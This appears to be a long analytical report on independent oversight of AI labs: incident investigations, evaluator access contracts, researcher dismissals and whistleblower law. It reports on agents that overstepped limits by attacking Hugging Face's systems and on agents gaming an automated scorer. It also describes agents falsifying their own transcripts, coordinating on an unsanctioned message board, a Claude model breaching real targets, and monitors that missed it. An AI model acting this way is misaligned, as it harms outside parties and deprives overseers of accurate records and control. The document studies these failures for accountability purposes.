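The teams then depend on the system that turns the conversations into answers. Suppose that a model sorts 250,000 conversations, 1 per cent of which concern some rare misuse, and that it catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 2,250 of the 2,500 real cases, along with 2,475 harmless conversations. The team would see 4,725 cases, or 1.9 per cent of the total, almost double the true rate. Outsiders who cannot read any of the conversations can't see which ones were wrongly flagged. They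 could test the system by inserting conversations whose correct classification they already know, or a few trusted people could be allowed to read a random sample.

The findings also depend on how the sample is chosen. If the company chooses which 250,000 conversations to include, a team can describe those accurately and still be wrong about the rest. A random sample of that size would be large enough to study common kinds of use, but would probably miss something that happens once in a million conversations.

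*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from March 2026, proposes that companies and third parties track several metrics on the automation of research. These include the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computing equipment instead of staff, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert human control. The first two would have helped with the question METR investigated. If AI were taking over research, one would expect spending to shift from salaries to computing and researchers to spend less time writing code and more time checking it.

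Neither figure would be conclusive alone. Spending on computing also rises when processors become more expensive or when a company trains a bigger model, and staff may misjudge how they spend their hours, much as they misjudge their productivity. But a company could publish both figures every few months without explaining its methods, so McCandlish's objection applies to them only weakly, although rivals might learn something about the company's budget.

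METR's assessment could go much deeper than regular figures from every laboratory would, because its staff could ask what a number meant and interview the people who produced it. But it covered one company once, and repeating it at five companies twice a year would take ten times the work, or about five person-years annually. Regular figures would be easier to misread, but they would show whether Anthropic's acceleration was unusual and give the next reviewers a baseline that nobody had chosen after seeing the results.

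## Investigations after incidents and disputes over what staff may tell outsiders

Unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which started from arguments the company had chosen to write down, an investigation after an accident starts from an unplanned event, and often a victim has evidence too. Several times in 2026, AI agents got into systems outside the laboratories that ran them. The dates when each party found out help show how knowledge moves between a laboratory and everyone else.

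### From the event to the first disclosure

| Incident | When it happened | Discovery and disclosure | Who disclosed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so the next day | The victim |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later | A notice to the government |
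| Three breaches by Anthropic's models during tests | From April | Anthropic searched its records and disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Anthropic |
| A fourth breach by an Anthropic model | January | Anthropic found it in August and disclosed it in September | Anthropic |
| Google's incident | May | Google confirmed it in September | The press |

Hugging Face contained the July attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an AI agent was behind them, but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Only OpenAI could match those events with its agents' records, which held the evidence of why the attack happened, and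 for several days nobody had connected the two.

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. Its technical report on the incident covers agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. The engineers who repair an outage may not be the people who would recognise misbehaving agents as its cause.

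The delay before outsiders hear of an incident has two parts:

delay = time to notice + time to tell

OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began and disclosed the finding a day later. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its fourth breach and a few weeks more to tell the public. A law that requires a report within a set number of days of discovery would shorten only the delay between discovery and disclosure. To discover breaches sooner, a company needs better logs and someone who reads them. Most of the 84 days in the Medicare case could have passed either before or after the developer discovered the incident, and the developer would deserve much more blame if it had known from the start.

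### Three visits to OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let outsiders examine some of its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they saw and the terms of their access in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them about $400,000 worth of model use.

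The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they tried to hide it. OpenAI added a question about whether the test the agents were taking had encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the damage extended, and whether the company's own investigation was sound. The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives 7 to 13 July, which matches the dates of nearly all the transcripts the investigators read.

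The events of May therefore fell outside the investigation. Why those warnings did not lead to action is probably the most important question about how knowledge spreads inside OpenAI, and the public has only the company's answer. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding of the incident.

OpenAI and the investigators had planned two days on the premises. The work took six days over three visits.

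| Visit | Transcripts | Records of the agents' message board | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | All 1.2 million entries | A much fuller account, but with most of the relevant activity missing |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | All 1.2 million entries | A nearly complete record of the main message board |

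The investigators discovered the gap by comparing two records of the same events. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI later found six of them, and estimated from a larger check that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the activity. If OpenAI had supplied only transcripts, the investigators could not have measured what was missing.

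Nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding the rest of the transcripts. It had picked the early ones by searching for signs of intrusion, which would tend to select the worst behaviour. The investigators asked for a broader set on 3 August, but OpenAI chose to go ahead without one because assembling it would take substantial extra time. Nine days later, after the investigators reported how much was missing, OpenAI invited them back to see a fuller set.

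On the third visit they repeated the check and linked 99 of 100 messages to an agent in their transcripts. They concluded that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 94.6 to almost 100 per cent, so "well over" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. The check would also miss an agent that read the board but never wrote on it.

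The fuller data also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 agents, or about 7 per cent, had done so, all in small and obvious tests. The investigators' first search for deception had covered between 10 and 30 transcripts. At a rate of 7 per cent, a random sample of 10 would contain no falsified transcripts 48 per cent of the time (0.93^10), and a sample of 30 would contain none 11 per cent of the time. If the investigators had published after the planned two days, they could easily have reported that the records were intact.

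### Findings from the transcripts

OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that a fault in the test made impossible to complete as intended. They aimed to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The agents worked hard to get round one check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on.

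The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone.

These findings depend heavily on software, because the transcripts were too long for people to read. If each of the 1,300 transcripts contained 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it did not make clear that an action was malicious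 and deceptive.

The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by Sol but were not confident that they would have detected it. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' motives, because anyone with the records can check a count in several ways. Having a second team repeat the analysis with another company's model would be a good test of that account.

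According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running all the models involved, complete transcripts or the means to reconstruct what happened, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators got nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine researchers in some depth, but they could not run the internal model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it meant the investigators could not test whether the model would behave the same way again.

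### Redactions, rewording and future invitations

OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, and the investigators paraphrased others. The paraphrasing matters most for questions about what an agent intended, because readers have to trust the investigators' interpretation of very cryptic text. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The report opens with a statement that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

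The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They admit that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, though they stand by their substantive claims.

This is an unusually candid admission. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften its wording even if the company never asks and no contract requires it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Readers cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without this pressure. It probably affects the report's emphasis more than its facts, because a reviewer would risk its reputation by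 misstating the number of agents but would risk very little by moving a criticism from the summary to page 60.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The company had drawn partly on the investigators' work, but the investigators had not seen the report beforehand or checked its claims. Agreement between the two documents is therefore not independent confirmation.

### Anthropic's second look

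Anthropic's first explanation of its breaches lasted only a few weeks. On 30 July the company described them as closer to operational failures. It said an evaluation partner had mistakenly left the test environments connected to the internet, and Claude seemed to have attacked real targets while believing they were part of a simulation. The evidence was that Claude repeatedly expressed this belief in its reasoning.

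In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation. Researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with changes that made it clearer that the systems were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's own statements.

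Anthropic attributes the mistake partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Quick disclosure is still better for the people affected, but a company's first explanation of why an incident happened deserves much less confidence than its account of what happened. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can now judge the model's reasoning.

Anthropic found the fourth breach because it was preparing for an outside investigation by METR. Its July search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained the breach from January, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, before METR had published anything.

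Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but Anthropic's tests showed that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Claude might have overlooked other cases for the same reason.

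METR's agreement with Anthropic on these incidents lasts eight weeks, and the two can extend it. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. In late October, METR's list of risk assessments did not include a report on the incidents. The Indian Express notes that METR's November assessment of AI research acceleration was a separate project.

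### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators need staff who are free to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood, and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers it fired of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. In September, its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages for their Signal chats with that person. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the inquiry began after a press article about a GPT-6 Astra design said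 to make the model's reasoning harder for people to follow.

The three deny leaking. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in the post, which was printed by The Indian Express (2026). He believes the real reason was his warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. In an open letter of 8 October, the three say that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, kept his managers informed, and had support from board members and executives.

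Wang says OpenAI told her that she had opened an executive's email. By her account in Financial Express, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and ignored her request to remove that access. She says she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and that it agreed with the letter's recommendations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Associated Press (2026) noted that the company was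 not more specific.

OpenAI has therefore not shown what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, or which rule they broke. Nor have the researchers shown that they lost their jobs because of their safety views, since an outspoken employee can also break a rule. The disappearing messages do not settle why they lost their jobs. Someone might turn the feature on for security or to hide a leak, and the messages that could have shown which may be gone.

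The Free Press Journal names the outside contact as Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators OpenAI had let into its offices. If that is right, some contact with him was part of Korbak's work, and the dispute is about which subjects and channels OpenAI had authorised. The open letter says that the company was developing its procedures during the investigation. A written list of what Korbak could discuss, and where, would have protected him and the company. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

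The three also warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Wang worried that employees would not dare to tell auditors what was going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The danger is plausible, because METR and Redwood relied on interviews to understand how OpenAI had assembled the data. Under the same contract, reviewers could learn much less from cautious staff than from staff who answered freely. There is no public evidence on whether OpenAI's staff have become more cautious, and OpenAI says that it encourages critical debate.

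The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify cutting ties with METR. That had not happened by late October. The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI announced it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. In response to the newspaper's story, OpenAI referred to a "pattern of misconduct" but again gave no details.

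### Earlier disputes and the "right to warn"

OpenAI had also fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. As in 2026, the company alleged a leak, the former employee described ordinary consultation, and the public could not check either account against the document.

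A month later, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement terms, which barred them for life from criticising the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice, released most former employees from the terms, and said that it had never taken anyone's shares back. The terms still make the record of those years harder to interpret, because someone who left in 2023 and said nothing may have had no complaint or may have kept quiet to protect a large sum.

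In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms and to provide an anonymous way to raise risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It also asked them to let staff criticise them publicly, as long as trade secrets were protected, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, and no law yet governed many of the risks that worried its signatories.

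### Legal protection for lawful but risky conduct

California partly addressed that argument with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), whose protections took effect in January 2026. The United States has no comparable federal law for AI workers. The European Union extends its general whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act.

| | Who has protection | Whom they may tell | Lawful but risky conduct |
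|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues able to investigate | Covered if it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| US federal law | Mainly people who report particular offences, such as securities fraud | Mainly the relevant agency, and in some cases a supervisor or Congress | Generally not covered |
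| European Union | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Internal channels, public authorities and, under some conditions, the public | Covered only if it breaches relevant EU law or defeats that law's purpose |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Hugging Face attack caused no harm on that scale, but an employee could still be protected for reporting it if they had reasonable cause to believe it revealed a danger of that size. SB 53 also protects reports that a developer has broken the act, even when the danger is smaller.

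California's list of recipients does not include outside evaluators or journalists. On this reading, SB 53 could protect Korbak's warnings to his managers if they met the standard, but not his conversations with METR. Staff who talk to evaluators therefore depend on the terms of the company's permission. A lawsuit could bring out facts that neither side has published. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, SB 53 requires the company to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

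Federal law covers some dangers indirectly. A company that assures investors its models are safe when it knows otherwise may break securities law, and an employee can report the false statement even if the underlying conduct is lawful. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill senators introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety as well as reports of violations. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

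The EU's whistleblower directive covers more than its wording suggests, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ignoring a serious danger can breach that duty, and the directive has protected people who report such breaches since August 2026. It also protects some public disclosures, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. It is much less clear how far the directive helps an engineer who works in San Francisco for an American company.

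### Why cases do not give a rate

One good case report can refute a general claim. The Hugging Face investigation showed that OpenAI's agents were not reliably isolated from one another, and that the company did not always notice when they were not. The fourth Anthropic breach showed that a company can search its records, announce what it found and still have missed something. But neither case shows how often such failures happen.

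Anthropic's figures show how much an incident rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The three breaches it disclosed in July took place in six test runs, out of 141,000 transcripts searched from tests where internet access seemed possible. That is about one in 23,500. All four breaches took seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the 481 million transcripts in the later search. The rates differ by a factor of almost 3,000, although they describe nearly the same incidents, because most of the 481 million transcripts came from other kinds of work. The higher rate is more relevant to someone planning a cybersecurity test, but neither is a good forecast for a new model in a new setting.

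Public cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Hugging Face, a technology company, could detect an intrusion and reconstruct thousands of events. A small firm with poor logs might never have noticed, and the developer might never have looked. Companies that search hardest will report the most incidents, so a laboratory with no reported incidents may be safer than Anthropic or may have searched less.

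Delays also distort recent counts. Outsiders waited at least 84 days to learn of the Medicare incident, the Google incident and Anthropic's January breach. If such delays are common, a count made in late November 2026 will miss many incidents since August, and an apparent improvement over the autumn could simply reflect late reporting.

To estimate how often incidents occur, investigators would need a definition of an incident fixed in advance, the number of runs in which one could have occurred, and a random sample of those runs for outsiders to examine. METR has proposed searching training data for similar behaviour, which would supply part of this.

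## Contracts and laws that govern outside access

An outsider can draw a random sample of a laboratory's records only if the company agrees or a law compels it. The company usually agrees through a contract that specifies who may see the evidence, who decides what it means and who may publish the result. Until recently there were few such contracts to examine. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that it had piloted informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others but had no formal arrangements for access. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced much fuller arrangements in autumn 2026.

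### Three tiers at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the promise in full.

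Anthropic published the terms on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact passages, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public. METR, the only evaluator in the third tier, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

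Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues working on alignment. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions, which the broadcaster CNA says cover customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal, but may not reveal the material itself.

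If Anthropic adopted a design that made a model's reasoning harder to follow, like the one reported for GPT-6 Astra, the exclusion of architecture might require METR to leave out the detail that best explained its concern. METR could still say that its report omitted something about the architecture.

These terms are also much narrower than the terms for METR's best-known work at Anthropic, its assessment of AI research acceleration. That assessment appeared three weeks later under an agreement that let Anthropic redact any nonpublic information. The October terms therefore do not necessarily apply to everything METR publishes about the company.

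SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights when the review is finished. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it means SecureBio is judging Anthropic's work while Anthropic decides whether to give it more access and wider rights. The review is public knowledge, so readers would at least notice if it never appeared.

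### What the companies asked for first

Anthropic seems to have wanted more control until shortly before the announcement. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. In September, Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

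The companies worried that embedded evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. Two precautions under discussion were having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The bar on working at two laboratories would do little harm if there were plenty of evaluators, but observation could do a lot, because employees with doubts are unlikely to voice them in front of a colleague assigned to watch the conversation.

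Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

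Neither reply directly contradicts the sources. Anthropic denied that the description fitted all of its talks, so it may fit some of them, and OpenAI's denial concerned only the full text. The sources were anonymous and may have had a stake in the negotiations, but Reuters also saw a contract that lets a company bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without its consent. If "confidential" means everything the company has not published, such a clause gives the company something close to a veto over the evidence an evaluator can publish, even if the evaluator can choose its own conclusions.

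### Four narrower agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this work as a supplement to the company's own evaluations. In September, Sam Altman went further and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

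| Assessor | Subject | Scope and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run, within which METR sets its own priorities; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
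| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training runs | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Some of this access is better than what outsiders had before. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not run the model behind most of the agents, whereas METR will be able to sample saved copies of a model from OpenAI's largest run and examine the records of its misbehaviour. But the access is still well short of an employee's, and Zvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

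The most serious limit is the lab's control over the people involved in an assessment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may talk to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, if someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

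Suppose that 50 employees know about a problem, five of them have serious doubts about how the company handled it, and the assessors interview ten. If the assessors picked the ten at random, they would have a 69 per cent chance of meeting at least one doubter. If OpenAI picked them, the chance could be anything from zero to 100 per cent, and the assessors would not know what it was. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to see people who are not on the list, but this helps only if they know whom to ask for.

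Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers who see several refusals in a report therefore have reason to trust its reassuring passages less, although some of the refused claims may have been wrong.

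Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Such messages are useful to an investigator because they record what people thought before they knew the outcome. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. The published terms support him on this point, though he is in a dispute with OpenAI.

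OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreements are more consistent with the accord, which does not mention employee-like access, than with what Altman promised.

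Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have announced any embedded evaluators. All three signed the accord, and Google and Meta took part in METR's risk assessment earlier in the year. Google DeepMind has also undergone an audit by AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Brundage saying that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work". A single audit, however thorough, does not give outsiders a continuing presence in the company.

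### Who chooses, who pays and who can end it

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so evaluators have a reason to stay acceptable to the companies, even if they would never change a finding. A record of favourable evaluations is also hard to interpret, because a company could invite only evaluators who already share its view of which risks matter. Each evaluator could work honestly and the public would still hear from a narrow range of critics.

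Payment arrangements differ between evaluators. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments or model evaluations, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. METR can afford to turn down this money because donors made about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to mid-September 2026, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. The roughly $400,000 of model use that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation is about 0.6 per cent of that sum. Losing such credits would hardly threaten METR's budget, but losing access to unreleased models would be much worse because METR cannot buy it anywhere.

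Protos also reports a claim by Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, that money from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, which includes a stake in Anthropic, reaches METR through grant-making organisations. Protos did not verify the claim. Moskovitz says his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, one of the grant-makers Bass names, says the shares did not go to his organisation. Even if the money did reach METR this way, the tie would be much looser than a fee from Anthropic. Readers would still want to know about a donor whose foundation gains when Anthropic does well, and METR could address the question by listing its large donors' holdings in AI companies.

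Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, has a much closer commercial tie to the company it will evaluate. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have been commercial partners since December 2025 and run a business group together. A harsh report by Faculty could therefore cost Accenture business elsewhere. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, has said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

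Financial auditing offers a precedent. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing it. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. AI evaluators have proposed a similar rule in an open letter, now with more than 200 signatures. The letter's minimum conditions for their work are control over their findings, broad access, protection from retaliation, and no other significant business between an evaluator and the laboratory it assesses. Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic seems to fail the last condition.

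Acquisition interest and social relationships can also tie outside organisations to laboratories. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some laboratory staff. Gyges argues that many METR staff would have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. The field is small enough that a strict rule of this kind might exclude many of the people able to do the work. A rule covering only who leads each project would exclude fewer of them.

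Refusing payment from companies reduces evaluators' conflicts of interest but may not supply enough evaluators. AVERI has a policy like METR's, taking no cash from frontier companies or their executives but accepting credits from six AI developers. Asked how to finance auditing on a larger scale, Brundage suggested, among other things, pooling industry funds. A shared fund would let companies pay for audits without any company paying its own auditor, provided the companies didn't decide who got the money.

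Companies can also end access easily. Gyges' central objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He wrote this a month before Anthropic gave up its veto over publication, but the October terms do not give METR a legal right to access. OpenAI has even less need to expel anyone, since Apollo's engagement ends after four months and Transluce's first one after six weeks. The company could avoid an awkward second report simply by declining to renew.

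### Bank examiners and six people

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Both see daily work and can ask about it as it happens. But a bank examiner in the United States has a legal right to the bank's records, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. A regulator can also order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only publish its findings.

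METR has one advantage over American bank regulators in that it can publish, while they keep their examination reports on individual banks confidential. Banking also suggests that a review can be sound even when the examined company pays for it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees those banks pay, but a bank cannot withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding.

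Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that the embedded team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and says auditors of large organisations find real problems in the areas they reach and miss the rest. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week. He was comparing it with what companies had allowed before, so both men could be right.

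METR's study of AI research acceleration gives a rough idea of what six people can do. It took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks. Six people have 312 person-weeks in a year, enough for about 11 studies of that size before allowing for holidays, training and emergencies. That many studies could answer a useful number of specific questions, but they are far too few to supervise a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once. Krell's objection is therefore strong against any claim that METR audits Anthropic as a whole, but weaker against the claim that METR can test particular statements by the company.

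More examiners would not fully solve the problem either. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades in London while dozens of examiners were working at the bank. METR would also struggle to send many more people, even if Anthropic allowed it. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it cannot hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

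### Evaluators compartmentalise too

Companies share secrets with METR partly because it limits what its own staff can see. As of February 2026, METR sorted its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The most restricted information includes which company provided an unreleased model, what the model can do and when METR is testing it. Only the researchers involved may know this, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even among themselves. They also make a secret copy of METR's analysis code for each evaluation, and nobody else at METR can read the model's answers.

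The rules also cover conversation. New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview. They learn not to confirm even that METR lacks access to something, because a series of such denials would reveal what it does have. They may say that a company's published safety policy lacks a certain component, but they should avoid saying that no laboratory is close to some capability, except in an official statement, because listeners might take this as inside knowledge.

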